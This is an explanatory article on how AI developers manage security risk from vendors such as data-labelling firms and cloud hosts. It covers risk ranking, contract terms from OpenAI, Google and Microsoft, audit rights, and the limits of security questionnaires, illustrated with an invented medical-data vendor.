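# Vendor security at AI developers: questionnaires, audits, contracts and the evidence that they work

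## Vendors, what they hold, and how customers manage the risk

Vendor security is the branch of information security concerned with outside companies. A business that gives a vendor its data, passwords or a connection to its network depends on the vendor's defences as well as its own, because an intruder who can't breach the business may still breach the vendor. Hospitals, banks and shops all face this risk, and so do AI developers, the companies that train or substantially adapt AI models. AI developers buy many services from vendors, including the work of specialists who write and grade training examples, computing capacity, and software for support and logins.

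A vendor is any outside company that supplies goods, services or software. Third-party risk management is how customers handle the risk vendors pose. They rank vendors, check them, sign contracts with them, monitor them and eventually cut off their access. Security staff call each specific safeguard a control, such as multi-factor login or a quarterly review of who may open which files.

### What the vendors hold

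Data-labelling firms hire people to write, sort and grade the examples a model learns from. Some of that work now needs experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes how platforms such as Mercor, which has suffered a breach, place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs to teach and grade models. These firms hold their workers' personal details. They also hold developers' grading instructions, which show what a developer wants its model to do and where the model still falls short.

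Vendors sometimes handle users' conversations too. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reported the accounts of four contract workers whom Meta had hired through two platforms, Alignerr and Outlier. The workers said they had seen chatbot users' real names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies, and that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on other clients'. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see, but that contractors on personalisation projects are allowed to access certain personal information.

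A vendor's record of what its customers order is also sensitive. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that after some staff from the labelling firm Scale AI joined Meta's superintelligence group, other labs moved work elsewhere to keep Meta from learning which data they wanted most.

Makers of training environments are a newer kind of vendor. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a booking site, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores it. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in and around this trade for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found that contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The vendor knows which skills the customer is paying to improve, and developers build some environments in-house partly to keep those priorities confidential. Exclusive deals cost roughly four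 to five times as much as shared ones, though buyers may want to deny rivals the product as much as to keep a secret. Vendors often don't know exactly how a lab uses what they sell, which limits what they could leak.

Hosting companies hold whatever runs on their machines. OpenAI publishes a list of the outside companies that process its business customers' data. The July 9, 2026 version lists 19, six of which supply cloud infrastructure. Anthropic also uses several cloud providers. OpenAI's list covers only customer data, so a firm that handled only training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would not appear on it. There is little public evidence about which vendors hold weights. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes the vendor list of Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. According to that list, Windsurf trains and hosts some of its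 custom models on computers from Crusoe and Modal, and both companies see code. A host that serves a model has the weights on its hardware, whether or not its staff can read them.

The rest of OpenAI's list is typical of a software company. Snowflake stores data for analysis, Okta handles user logins, and TaskUs and Accenture supply people for customer support and content moderation. An analytics or support vendor may hold only names, email addresses and complaints, but anyone who controls a login vendor may be able to enter other systems as somebody else.

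Consultants can pose a security risk even when they hold almost no data, because they may have access to a company's systems. OpenAI reserves the right to run extra security checks on subcontractors' staff before they access its systems or its customers' systems.

### The steps, with an invented vendor

The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in June 2023 by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, is one of the fullest public descriptions of how a customer should manage vendor risk. It is written for banks and is not legally binding even on them, but the stages it describes also apply reasonably well to an AI developer. In September 2026 the regulators proposed a shorter, looser replacement. The comment period runs to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026),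 and the 2023 text stands until the replacement is final.

Suppose a developer hires Larkfield, a two-year-old company with 40 employees and 900 doctors on contract. The doctors write and grade medical answers.

The developer first has to know that Larkfield is a vendor. A research team started a pilot with Larkfield on a company credit card, and Larkfield was added to the inventory only when the finance department queried an invoice. The 2023 guidance treats a complete inventory as part of sound practice. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that, under the proposed replacement, banks could decide against extensive inventories of low-risk relationships such as clerical help. That would save work, but somebody must look at a relationship before calling it low-risk, which nobody had done for Larkfield.

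The customer then ranks its vendors. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, suggests three criteria: how important the vendor's product is to the business, how sensitive the data is, and how much access the vendor has to the customer's systems. Larkfield would rank near the bottom by spending, but the developer puts it in the top tier because it holds excerpts from users' medical conversations, the developer's grading guide and an access key to a storage folder.

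The tier decides how hard the developer looks before it signs. A NIST draft separates basic due diligence, which is desk research in public sources, from an enhanced kind that draws on commercial datasets and specialist tools. For a top-tier vendor the developer will also want evidence from Larkfield itself, or from someone who has examined it:

- a self-attestation, which is the vendor's own unchecked statement about its controls, often in the form of a completed questionnaire
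- an attestation report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's description of its controls (SOC 2 is the common one)
- a certification that the company's management system meets a standard such as ISO 27001
- a security rating, a score that a rating firm computes from what it can observe from outside

The questions have to fit the vendor. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an online personnel system, where the customer asks about privacy and cloud security, with a hardware maintenance firm, where it asks about physical access and insiders. Larkfield needs some questions of both kinds, because its doctors work from home on their own screens.

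Larkfield sends an attestation report that covers the payroll system but not the platform on which the doctors read conversations. It also declines a site visit. For refusals like this, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies advise documenting the gap and then finding other information, adding controls, or considering a different vendor. The developer decides to keep the conversations on its own platform and let the doctors log in there.

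Lawyers then negotiate the contract, which can set a deadline for reporting breaches, give the customer a right to audit (to inspect the vendor's records, systems or premises), restrict subcontracting, and specify who pays for what. NIST says the contract should also state how the customer may verify compliance.

Customers monitor vendors because the vendors' answers become outdated. Eight months in, Larkfield has 4,000 doctors and has hired a transcription company that none of the first-round paperwork mentions. That company is a fourth party, a vendor's vendor with which the developer has no contract. A flow-down clause would oblige Larkfield to impose its own security duties on the company. The regulators' list of things to monitor includes new subcontractors, changes in key staff, finances and lapsed insurance.

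When the project ends, the developer revokes the storage key, closes the doctors' accounts and asks Larkfield to return or delete any data it still has. Offboarding is easy to neglect because nobody is waiting for Larkfield's work by then. If the key is forgotten, a thief can still use it after the contract expires, and old copies of the data may remain in backups that the developer cannot inspect.

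### What the customer cannot see and the vendor does not pay

All these steps respond to two difficulties. One is that customers cannot easily check a vendor's security for themselves. Larkfield knows, or could find out, whether it reviews access rights every quarter, but the developer has to take somebody's word for it. If customers cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones, the careful vendor cannot charge for its care and may lose the bid to a cheaper rival.

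Banks have this problem even with regulators' support. Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that regulators think core service providers, which run banks' central systems, sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Bank regulators can use legal authority to examine a vendor's work for a bank where circumstances warrant. An AI developer usually has only its bargaining power, which is considerable with Larkfield but probably slight with a giant cloud company.

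The other difficulty is that the vendor bears only part of the loss from a breach. Suppose a control costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a breach by *d*, and a breach costs the vendor and customer *L* in total. The control is worth having when *c* < *d* × *L*. But a vendor that bears a share *s* of the loss and considers only money will buy the control only when *c* < *d* × *s* × *L*. It will leave out any control whose cost falls between those two amounts, even though the control is worth having for the two companies together.

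These invented figures illustrate the gap between a vendor's losses and the total. A breach at Larkfield would cost the developer $50 million and Larkfield $3 million in clean-up and lost business. The contract lets the developer recover at most $2 million from Larkfield, which would therefore bear at most $5 million of the $53 million total. A control that costs $300,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 4% to 2% would reduce expected losses by about $1.06 million a year. Larkfield would save at most $100,000 of that, less than the $300,000 cost, so it declines the control.

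One remedy is a higher limit on liability, and under the 2023 guidance, banks should consider whether such limits are in proportion to the possible loss. With a $20 million limit, Larkfield's expected saving rises to $460,000 and the control becomes worth buying. But a firm with $4 million in the bank cannot pay $20 million, even if its contract requires it. Insurance would help with the payment, though it would also shift part of the loss away from Larkfield again, unless the insurer charges careless firms more.

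The developer could instead pay $300,000 for the control, since it stands to save $960,000 a year. But it would then need to know that the vendor had spent the money on security, which is the information problem again.

The gap is much smaller when a vendor depends on a few large customers. If a breach would destroy a business worth $30 million, Larkfield has reason enough to buy the control even if no contract clause requires it. Concern for its reputation can therefore have the same effect as a contract, provided that customers hear about the breach and leave.

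### Four jobs for an instrument

Questionnaires, reports, ratings and clauses all get described as ways to "reduce vendor risk", which hides how different their jobs are. An instrument can do any of these:

- **Selection**: it helps the customer choose safer vendors. A report that exposed Larkfield's weak platform before signing would do this.
- **Incentive**: it makes a vendor invest in security that it would otherwise skip. Higher liability can do this, and so can a customer that refuses to buy without a certificate.
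- **Containment**: it limits what a breach exposes. If Larkfield never receives users' names, a thief cannot steal them there.
- **Response**: it speeds up the reaction to a breach or pays for it. Notice deadlines and insurance belong here.

Each job needs its own kind of evidence. If certified vendors suffered fewer breaches, that would support using certification to select vendors. It would not show that certification made them safer, because careful firms may be the ones that apply. Evidence of an incentive effect would have to show that vendors changed their behaviour when the requirement arrived. The test of containment is how much a breach exposed. The test of response is how quickly the customer heard and how much money it recovered, so a 48-hour notice clause can work well even at a vendor with very poor security.

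### Paper controls and technical limits

A paper control is a promise, policy or record that works only if people act on it. A technical limit is built into a system and holds whether or not anyone remembers the policy, as when a server rejects every login without a second factor. Nour Eldin and colleagues give two questions that look alike, one asking whether the vendor has a documented access policy and the other whether it reviews access rights periodically. The second gets closer to practice, but a yes to either still describes what people do rather than a technical limit.

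Contracts can mix administrative and technical controls. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* requires confidentiality agreements and annual training as well as encryption and enforced multi-factor login. A clause requiring encryption protects data only once someone turns the encryption on.

Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI out of Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which draws on Business Insider's review of 85 documents. Some of the files were marked "confidential", and outsiders could edit some of them. At least seven were instruction manuals for Google's projects. Restricted sharing would have kept out a stranger who came across a link, which a confidentiality label could not do.

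The developer can impose many technical limits itself, without relying on what the vendor says about its own security. It can strip names from conversations before it sends them, issue keys that expire, or keep the data on its own platform, as Larkfield's customer did. OpenAI says it limits moderation vendors in this way, sharing samples of flagged content that the vendor's platform keeps only during review.

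These limits cannot remove all access, because the vendor needs something to work on. A doctor has to read an answer to grade it, and she can photograph her screen. The developer relies on vetting, confidentiality agreements and the threat of a lawsuit to manage that remaining exposure.

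## What a vendor's security contract requires and what the customer may inspect

Contracts make a customer's security expectations legally enforceable. Most such contracts are private, but OpenAI publishes its *Supplier Security Measures*, the security terms of its agreements with suppliers of goods, services or software. The version dated June 23, 2025 covers 21 subjects, from staff screening to the disposal of old disks. The limit on the vendor's liability is in the separate main agreement.

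### Precise duties and elastic ones

Some of these duties contain a number or name a technology, so anyone with the right records could tell whether the vendor had met them. Others turn on a phrase such as "industry standard" or "commercially reasonable", and the two companies, or eventually a judge, have to work out what the vendor owed. OpenAI mixes the two kinds:

| Subject | Precise duty | Elastic duty |
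|---|---|---|
| Staff | Screen everyone who will have access to OpenAI's data, where local law allows | Follow "industry standard" practices for vetting and training |
| Access | Revoke credentials within one business day of a transfer or termination; review access at least quarterly | Follow "industry standard" practices for managing access |
| Software flaws | Fix critical and high-severity flaws affecting OpenAI's data within 60 days, or tell OpenAI what protects the data instead and what risk remains | Install patches in a time "commensurate with the risk" |
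| Checks | Commission an independent audit every year | Assess its own controls "regularly" |
| Incidents | Notify OpenAI within 48 hours | Take "reasonable measures" against further incidents |
| Questionnaires | None | Make "commercially reasonable efforts" to complete them |

Vendors of online services must also commission a yearly penetration test, a simulated attack by outside specialists. The test must cover the service, everything the vendor exposes to the internet, and the vendor's internal corporate network. OpenAI receives an executive summary and proof that the test took place. The summary may leave out details that a security engineer would want.

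The precise duties would be a lot of work for a labelling firm. OpenAI counts contractors and temporary workers as the vendor's personnel, so Larkfield, the invented medical-data vendor, would have to verify every doctor's identity and screen each one who sees the data. It grew from 900 doctors to 4,000 in eight months, so it would have had about 90 new doctors to check each week. It could not use doctors in countries under comprehensive US sanctions, places the State Department advises Americans not to visit, or regions with active fighting.

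The one-day rule for credentials also fits gig work badly. The one day is counted from when someone transfers or leaves, but a doctor who stops logging in may never formally leave. Her account could stay open until the next quarterly review, and anyone who had stolen her password could use it until then.

Physical security would be even harder to provide. OpenAI requires it at every location where someone may store or open its data, and lists 24-hour video surveillance among the vendor's duties. That is reasonable for an office or a data centre but impractical in 4,000 doctors' homes, so the two companies would have to agree an exception or keep the data off the doctors' computers.

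Contracts use flexible words like "reasonable" partly because one set of terms has to cover both a cloud host and a two-person consultancy. Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024), which contains its terms for vendors that handle its data, defines "reasonable" by the size and complexity of the vendor's business, the nature of the information, and the need to protect it. For Larkfield these factors conflict, because its small size suggests modest security but the medical conversations it handles suggest strong security.

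A precise duty can be less strict than a vague one. Sixty days is a long time to leave a serious flaw open, but a vendor that takes 59 can cite the contractual deadline in its defence. A duty to act in a way "commensurate with the risk" might require a fix within days, if the customer could persuade a judge that it did.

### What the vendor owes after a breach

Under OpenAI's terms, a vendor must reimburse OpenAI for a security incident only when the vendor's own breach of the measures caused it. The clause covers the out-of-pocket costs of steps that data protection law requires or that the two companies agree on, such as notices to the people affected, a call centre and credit monitoring. The liability cap in the main agreement limits the amount.

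Suppose Larkfield had signed this clause with a $2 million cap. A breach costs the developer $50 million, of which $3 million goes on notices, a call centre and credit monitoring. The other $47 million comes from a delayed product and from rivals' knowledge of its grading guide. What Larkfield owes depends on how the intruder got in:

- The intruder used the account of a doctor whose contract Larkfield had ended three weeks earlier. Larkfield had missed the one-day deadline, so it owes $2 million. The cap removes the last $1 million of the eligible costs.
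- The intruder used a serious flaw that Larkfield had discovered 40 days earlier and not yet fixed. Larkfield says it had 20 days left. The developer replies that the patching clause required faster action. They would probably settle somewhere between nothing and $2 million.
- The intruder used a flaw that nobody knew about, and Larkfield had met all its duties. It owes nothing under this clause.

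Raising the cap to $20 million would add only $1 million to the first result, because the clause covers $3 million of the loss. To recover any of the other $47 million, the developer would need another basis in the main agreement, such as general damages for breach of contract. A higher cap gives the vendor more reason to invest in security only if the contract also makes the vendor liable for the larger losses.

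One way to widen that liability is an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, most often from claims by outsiders. If users sued the developer over the Larkfield breach, an indemnity could oblige Larkfield to pay for the defence and any settlement. Such terms can be one-sided. OpenAI's June 2026 terms for merchants' product feeds cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify and defend OpenAI, although these merchants are not its vendors. Companies tend to write terms that favour themselves, and when an AI developer buys from a giant cloud company, the cloud company may write the terms.

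Some contracts remove the vendor's liability cap for the loss the customer fears most. In its standard purchase order terms, Microsoft (2024) forbids vendors to use its materials or confidential information to train or improve any AI model without its written consent. A vendor that does so loses its liability cap for claims over that breach. In its Supplier Code of Conduct, updated in October, OpenAI (2026) also bars vendors from using its data for model training, but the code attaches no special liability to the ban.

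Even with unlimited liability, the developer can recover only what the vendor can pay. If a judgment bankrupted Larkfield, the developer would have to share the vendor's $4 million with other creditors. The *Supplier Security Measures* do not require insurance, though the main agreement might.

The customer may be able to recover money more easily by withholding payment on the vendor's invoices. Microsoft's terms let it deduct what a vendor owes it from what it owes the vendor. Vendors invoice monthly in arrears, and Microsoft pays after 60 days unless it takes a 2% discount for paying within ten. If Larkfield billed $1 million a month on 60-day terms, the developer would usually owe it at least $2 million. The developer could keep that money without first winning a lawsuit and collecting from Larkfield, although Larkfield might sue to get it back.

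Termination works even against a vendor with no money. Google may cut off a vendor's access to protected information as soon as it reasonably determines that the vendor is not complying, and may end the agreement if the vendor fails to correct a material problem within a reasonable time. Cutting off access is more useful during an incident because it stops further exposure while the two companies argue about fault, though neither measure recovers data already stolen.

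Leaving a vendor costs the customer money too, and a threat to leave is weak when nobody else can do the work. Google requires some outsourcing vendors to pay the reasonable cost of moving the work to another provider if their failure to comply gives Google reasonable grounds to suspend or terminate. This makes the threat more credible if the vendor can pay and another provider exists.

### Inspecting the vendor

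A right to audit lets the customer decide what to examine. The vendor hires the auditor who writes a SOC 2 or similar report, and that report may cover systems the customer does not care about, as Larkfield's payroll report did. A developer with a right to audit could send someone to look at the platform on which doctors read conversations.

OpenAI's vendors must provide a summary or full copy of their yearly independent audit on request. OpenAI, or an auditor it appoints, may also review relevant books, records and facilities on reasonable notice, during the agreement and for one year afterwards. The extra year matters because the vendor should have returned or deleted OpenAI's data by then, and an inspection is one of the few ways to check.

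A separate data processing addendum from OpenAI (2023) contains a narrower right to audit. OpenAI may audit the vendor when a law or regulator requires it, or when OpenAI reasonably believes that the vendor is breaking the contract. It normally gives ten business days' written notice, but it can skip this if it reasonably believes a data breach has occurred or if the vendor is in material breach. After a data breach, the vendor must itself investigate the cause, give OpenAI a written report and correct what it finds.

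The addendum overrides the rest of the agreement wherever they conflict, so a reluctant vendor might argue that OpenAI needs one of the addendum's reasons before it can inspect anything. OpenAI could answer that the agreement's broad inspection right doesn't conflict with the addendum's narrow one. Only the broad right allows a routine check before anything has gone wrong.

Ten business days is also long enough for Larkfield to close every forgotten account before the inspectors arrive, and a list of current accounts would then show no problems. Old logs would reveal more, because they could show when Larkfield closed each account and whether anyone had used it after the doctor left. OpenAI requires vendors to keep audit records and hand over logs on request, so it can make some of these checks without a visit.

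An audit clause may not cover what an AI developer most wants to protect. Google may audit a vendor once a year, under a plan the two companies agree in advance, but only on how the vendor protects personal information. An instruction manual for graders, like those Scale AI left open on Google Docs, would usually contain no personal information, so the clause wouldn't apply to it. For other confidential information, another clause requires the vendor to complete Google's assessments and to give reasonable access to staff, documents and infrastructure.

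Audits cost both sides money. OpenAI's addendum requires the vendor to help with an audit at no additional cost to OpenAI, so the vendor pays for its own staff's time. A large vendor can employ people for this, but at a 40-person company with a dozen customers, annual inspections by each customer would take up a good deal of the time of whoever runs security.

Shared systems also make inspection harder. If Larkfield rents its servers from a cloud company, the developer's contract with Larkfield gives the developer no right to enter the cloud company's data centre. The developer will probably have to rely on the cloud company's own audit reports. Larkfield may also run several AI developers' projects on the same platform. OpenAI requires vendors to separate its data from other customers' data, but an inspector checking that separation may see what a rival is buying.

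A pooled audit can reduce both the cost and the exposure. Several customers appoint one team to inspect a vendor they share, and each receives the results. AI developers would need the team to be independent and to keep each customer's project details from the others. The customers would also have to agree on the questions, so each would have less control than in its own inspection.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not state in their vendor terms how often they use these rights, so the terms are poor evidence that anyone inspects. The terms do suggest that reports often replace visits. Google, for example, may accept a SOC 2, ISO 27001 or similar report from the previous 12 months instead of its own audit of the same controls, if an officer of the vendor certifies that there are no known material changes. An unused right can still be valuable if the vendor thinks the customer might use it,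 but the vendor becomes less likely to think so with every year that nobody visits.

### How Google and Microsoft check their vendors

Anthropic does not appear to publish comparable vendor terms. Google and Microsoft do, and they have gone about checking vendors in quite different ways.

If a vendor processes Google's protected information on its own systems, or connects to Google's internal ones, Google may run a penetration test (a simulated attack) on the vendor's systems every year, and more often after a serious flaw or incident. It can instead accept the results of a test that the vendor commissioned. To avoid disrupting the service, Google will test a copy of the system if the vendor shows that the copy works like the real one, but a copy might not contain the real system's forgotten accounts. Vendors have up to 90 days to fix or mitigate a material flaw, while OpenAI allows 60 days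 for critical and high-severity flaws.

Google's strictest terms apply to outsourcing vendors with at least 15 people who serve Google from the vendor's own premises and have access to protected information on Google's systems or devices. These people must work in a closed room with no phones, cameras, bags or papers of their own. Guards must be on site all day, every day, and Google may make random inspections. These rules come close to a technical barrier against a grader photographing her screen, but they require an office and would not suit specialists who grade answers at home between other jobs.

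Microsoft relies much more on its purchasing system. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), each enrolled vendor must declare every year whether it meets the company's data protection requirements. It has 90 days to do so, with no extensions. If it is late, its status changes from green to red and Microsoft will not process new purchase orders for work that the programme covers. This gives the vendor's sales staff a reason to care about security terms they might otherwise ignore. New vendors cannot start work until they have finished the process, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page.

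Microsoft can give a vendor green status on the vendor's word alone. Vendors choose a profile that describes what data they handle and where, and the profile determines how much evidence Microsoft requires. A vendor that processes less sensitive personal data on its own systems, on Microsoft's instructions, may need only its own declaration. If it uses a subcontractor for that work, it must also provide an independent assessment or an accepted set of certificates. Vendors have some reason not to understate their risk, because Microsoft's staff cannot give them work outside their approved profile.

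The vendor chooses and pays the independent assessor. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) lists 63 requirements, including 18 under security and 13 under AI systems. The assessor checks the vendor's answers against evidence such as contracts and records, but does not decide which requirements apply. The vendor must correct any failure before it submits the assessor's letter.

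This gets problems fixed, but Microsoft may not learn from the letter whether a vendor passed at once or needed months of repairs, which would help it choose between vendors. It can ask the assessor for the underlying test documents if it has a reason to look.

### Raising the requirements for existing vendors

In November 2025, OpenAI announced that it had stopped using Mixpanel, an analytics vendor that had suffered a breach. It also promised wider security reviews and stricter requirements for all its vendors (*What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, 2025).

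OpenAI's published general terms seem not to have changed since. A copy of the *Supplier Security Measures* archived on June 23, 2026 still carried the date June 23, 2025. OpenAI's October 2026 code of conduct refers vendors to those measures and repeats the 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which applies unless a vendor's own agreement sets a shorter one. OpenAI may have raised its requirements in individual contracts or during its reviews, where outsiders would not see the change.

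New terms on a website do not necessarily bind a vendor that signed the old ones. Under Microsoft's (2024) template for vendor services agreements, a new policy binds the vendor after 30 days unless the vendor objects that the policy would materially affect its work. If Microsoft and the vendor cannot agree and no change in the law requires the policy, the vendor may finish its outstanding work under the old rules and then leave the agreement. Google has less freedom to change its addendum, because it may not make changes that materially harm either side's rights, except for those the law requires and a few administrative ones.

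OpenAI published stricter terms on June 26, 2026, but only for vendors of professional services, including those that work for OpenAI's customers on its behalf. These vendors have 15 days to fix critical flaws, 30 for high-severity ones and 90 for moderate ones, unless OpenAI approves a different schedule. They must name everyone on the project 15 days before it starts and update the list within 24 hours of any change. Nobody on the list may do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. The restriction applies to individuals, so a consultancy can still serve two rival labs with separate teams.

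Some of the newer terms are looser. The 2025 measures require single sign-on (a central login) for all interactive access to the systems that matter, while the professional-services terms require it only "where feasible". The newer terms also require a periodic independent audit instead of a yearly one, and set no interval for penetration tests. Some of this flexibility may suit consultants who work mainly inside a customer's systems, but looser terms make it harder to show that a vendor has broken its contract.

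That matters less for reimbursement than it would under the 2025 measures. OpenAI requires professional-services vendors to repay reasonable remediation costs that a security incident causes, within the liability limits, whether or not they broke the security terms. If Larkfield had signed this version, it would owe $2 million even for the flaw nobody knew about.

These vendors must also report without delay any gap between the terms and their practice, and OpenAI must approve the plan for closing it. Under the 2025 measures, a vendor that admitted a gap could be giving OpenAI proof that it owed OpenAI money after a breach. The newer clause removes that reason to keep quiet, although the vendor might still fear losing the contract.

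## Security questionnaires and vendors' statements about themselves

A self-attestation, such as a vendor's report of a gap in its own security, proves only that someone at the vendor made the statement on a particular date. Customers collect these statements mostly through questionnaires, which cost little to send and which even a young company without an auditor can complete.

Customers were sending vendors security questions by the late 1990s. The practice spread after 2005, when the membership organisation Shared Assessments developed a standard questionnaire, SIG, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025).

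### The standard questionnaires

SIG (Standardized Information Gathering) is a library from which the customer picks questions. The 2025 edition has 1,936, according to Shared Assessments' *The 2025 Standardized Information Gathering Questionnaire (SIG)*. Most customers would start from either Lite, a ready-made selection of 128 questions for vendors that need only a basic check, or Core, a selection of 627 for vendors that hold sensitive or regulated data. The invented vendor Larkfield, which has 40 employees, would probably get Core. Answering it would take about 52 hours of work at five minutes a question.

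The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a yes-or-no questionnaire for cloud service providers called the CAIQ (Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire). The copy that Nour Eldin and colleagues used in their experiments had 260 questions in 17 subject areas. Providers submit the completed form to the alliance's STAR registry, so customers can look up the answers without sending their own questionnaire (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Level 1*, 2026).

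US universities use HECVAT (Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit), a free spreadsheet that volunteers from universities and their vendors maintain. The current version has 321 questions, according to SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?*.

Few people at a vendor could answer a whole security questionnaire alone. EDUCAUSE, the university technology association that helped create HECVAT, warns vendors in its *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* that the form may have to pass between several people. SIG users can send the workbook to in-house experts and merge their answers.

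HECVAT's volunteers have decided which answer to each question counts as "compliant" and how much weight it carries. Compliant answers raise the vendor's score and other answers lower it. A university can override these judgements, leave out subjects that don't apply, and mark some questions as non-negotiable. Many universities read the total like a school grade, according to EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. A vendor with a good total may still have failed a critical or non-negotiable question, so reviewers can see those questions on a separate sheet with their own scores.

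SIG does not include correct answers, but the customer can enter the answers it expects and have the software compare them with the vendor's, as Shared Assessments' *Basic Functionality* describes. A careless customer may skip this step. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* (2026), a guide to the company's risk-management software, warns that the sample questionnaires treat every yes as correct until the customer changes the settings. If one of the questions were "Do any staff share passwords?", a vendor would get credit for answering yes.

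### "Is multi-factor authentication enforced?"

Larkfield answers yes to this question, and every doctor and employee must enter a code from a phone when logging in. But each night a program copies the doctors' finished work to another server. It logs in through a service account, an account for software instead of a person. The program can't enter a code from a phone, so an engineer exempted the account from the second factor and saved its password in a script. Anyone who finds the script can log in and read everything the doctors have written.

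Larkfield's compliance manager was thinking about people when she answered, and her answer is true of them. The developer would have learned more by asking which accounts can log in without a second factor, what each one can access, and what else restricts it. Larkfield couldn't have answered those questions with a yes and would have had to list the service account. The developer could then have asked Larkfield to accept that account's logins only from one server and to replace its saved password with credentials that expire.

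### Why answers mislead, and what customers can do

For *Trust, Because You Can't Verify*, Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people in charge of technology or its security at seven US universities. One university used five mandatory questions from its state, two of them about security, and would not buy from a vendor that answered no to any of them. A rule like that may push an honest vendor to fix a weakness, but a dishonest vendor can see which answer it must give to make the sale. Another interviewee saw limited value in asking vendors such questions, because a university cannot detect a lie.

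A customer that relied on a vendor's written lie may be able to sue for misrepresentation. If the contract incorporates the questionnaire, a false answer is also a breach of contract. OpenAI's clause on questionnaires only requires vendors to make an effort to complete them, so OpenAI might need another clause to sue for breach over a false answer. Even then, Larkfield could argue that its "yes" about multi-factor login was true. A customer that had asked for a list of exempt accounts and received an incomplete one would have a much stronger case.

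Some questions are unclear because the customer doesn't understand them either. For *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people at 15 small and medium-sized Danish software firms about how they demonstrate their security to customers, then discussed the findings in a workshop with six of them. Firms faced questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions, which were often similar but not identical across customers. One manager said when the firm asked customers to explain their questions, several admitted they did not know what they were asking.

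Direct conversation between vendor and customer helps with this. Some of the Danish firms hold live sessions in which they show the customer their systems and code and answer questions from what is on the screen. Such a session would probably have exposed Larkfield's service account if the developer had sent somebody who knew to ask about it.

The person filling in the form may also be mistaken. Larkfield's compliance manager may not have known about the service account, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would not have changed her answer. A request for evidence might have changed it, because she would have had to ask an engineer for a list of accounts and their login settings, and the engineer would have seen the exemption.

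Even correct answers become outdated. EDUCAUSE asks vendors to update their HECVAT at least once a year, and in July 2025 it retired a shared index of completed forms, many of which were out of date. Vendors can copy their answers from an old SIG into a new one, which saves hours but makes it easy to repeat answers that are no longer true. Larkfield grew so fast that some of its answers would probably have been wrong before the first annual update.

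Customers could catch many of these errors by checking, but they seldom have the staff. One official whom Kelso and colleagues interviewed said that the security team could not check every statement by every vendor. Some software never reached that team because individual departments had bought it for $40 a month.

A customer can still check a few answers. If Larkfield has lied in one of 20 critical answers and the developer demands proof of five chosen at random, it has a one-in-four chance of picking the false one. That may be enough to deter a vendor that would lose a large contract, provided the vendor doesn't know in advance which five it will have to prove.

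Unchecked answers can be informative too. One university official thought two-word answers showed that a vendor was not serious, and found some reassurance in detailed ones. Feldman, who managed IT security at a US college, wrote on a mailing list in 2021 that vendors that refused to complete the HECVAT questionnaire were usually new to the market or to higher education and had immature security programmes. One vendor had scored itself, sent the result as a PDF and refused to provide the spreadsheet.

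Filling in the form can also lead a vendor to improve its security. The Danish participants said questionnaires helped firms find their own gaps, though one said firms often lost interest in fixing them once the form was complete. The customer could prevent some of this by agreeing on a deadline for each fix with the vendor and asking for proof when the deadline arrives.

Both interview studies are good evidence of how questionnaires go wrong, but they are too small to show how often. Asadi and colleagues interviewed only vendors and did not examine the security of the vendors' systems.

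### Do the answers predict incidents?

A company applying for cyber insurance, like a vendor, has to describe its own security to somebody whose approval it wants. For *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' self-assessments with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, its analysts divided the share of "no" companies that had an incident by the share of "yes" companies that had one. A ratio above 1 means that companies answering "yes" were less likely to have had an incident.

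| What the company says it does | Companies answering yes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uses software that enforces secure settings on its systems | 96% | 5.58 |
| Manages administrator rights on staff computers with a dedicated tool | 35% | 2.92 |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Sends staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |

The question would not help a customer much in choosing vendors, even though the first ratio is large. Across all companies, 9.6% had an incident that year. If the same rate holds for those that answered this question, about 45% of the companies that said no had an incident, compared with 8% of those that said yes. But so many said yes that they still account for about four-fifths of the incidents, so a customer that rejected every company that said no would have avoided only about a fifth of them.

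The patching question divides companies more evenly. By the same calculation, about 5% of those aiming to patch within seven days had an incident, compared with 11% of the rest. A customer that insisted on seven days would have roughly halved its risk per vendor, but would have turned away three-quarters of the companies.

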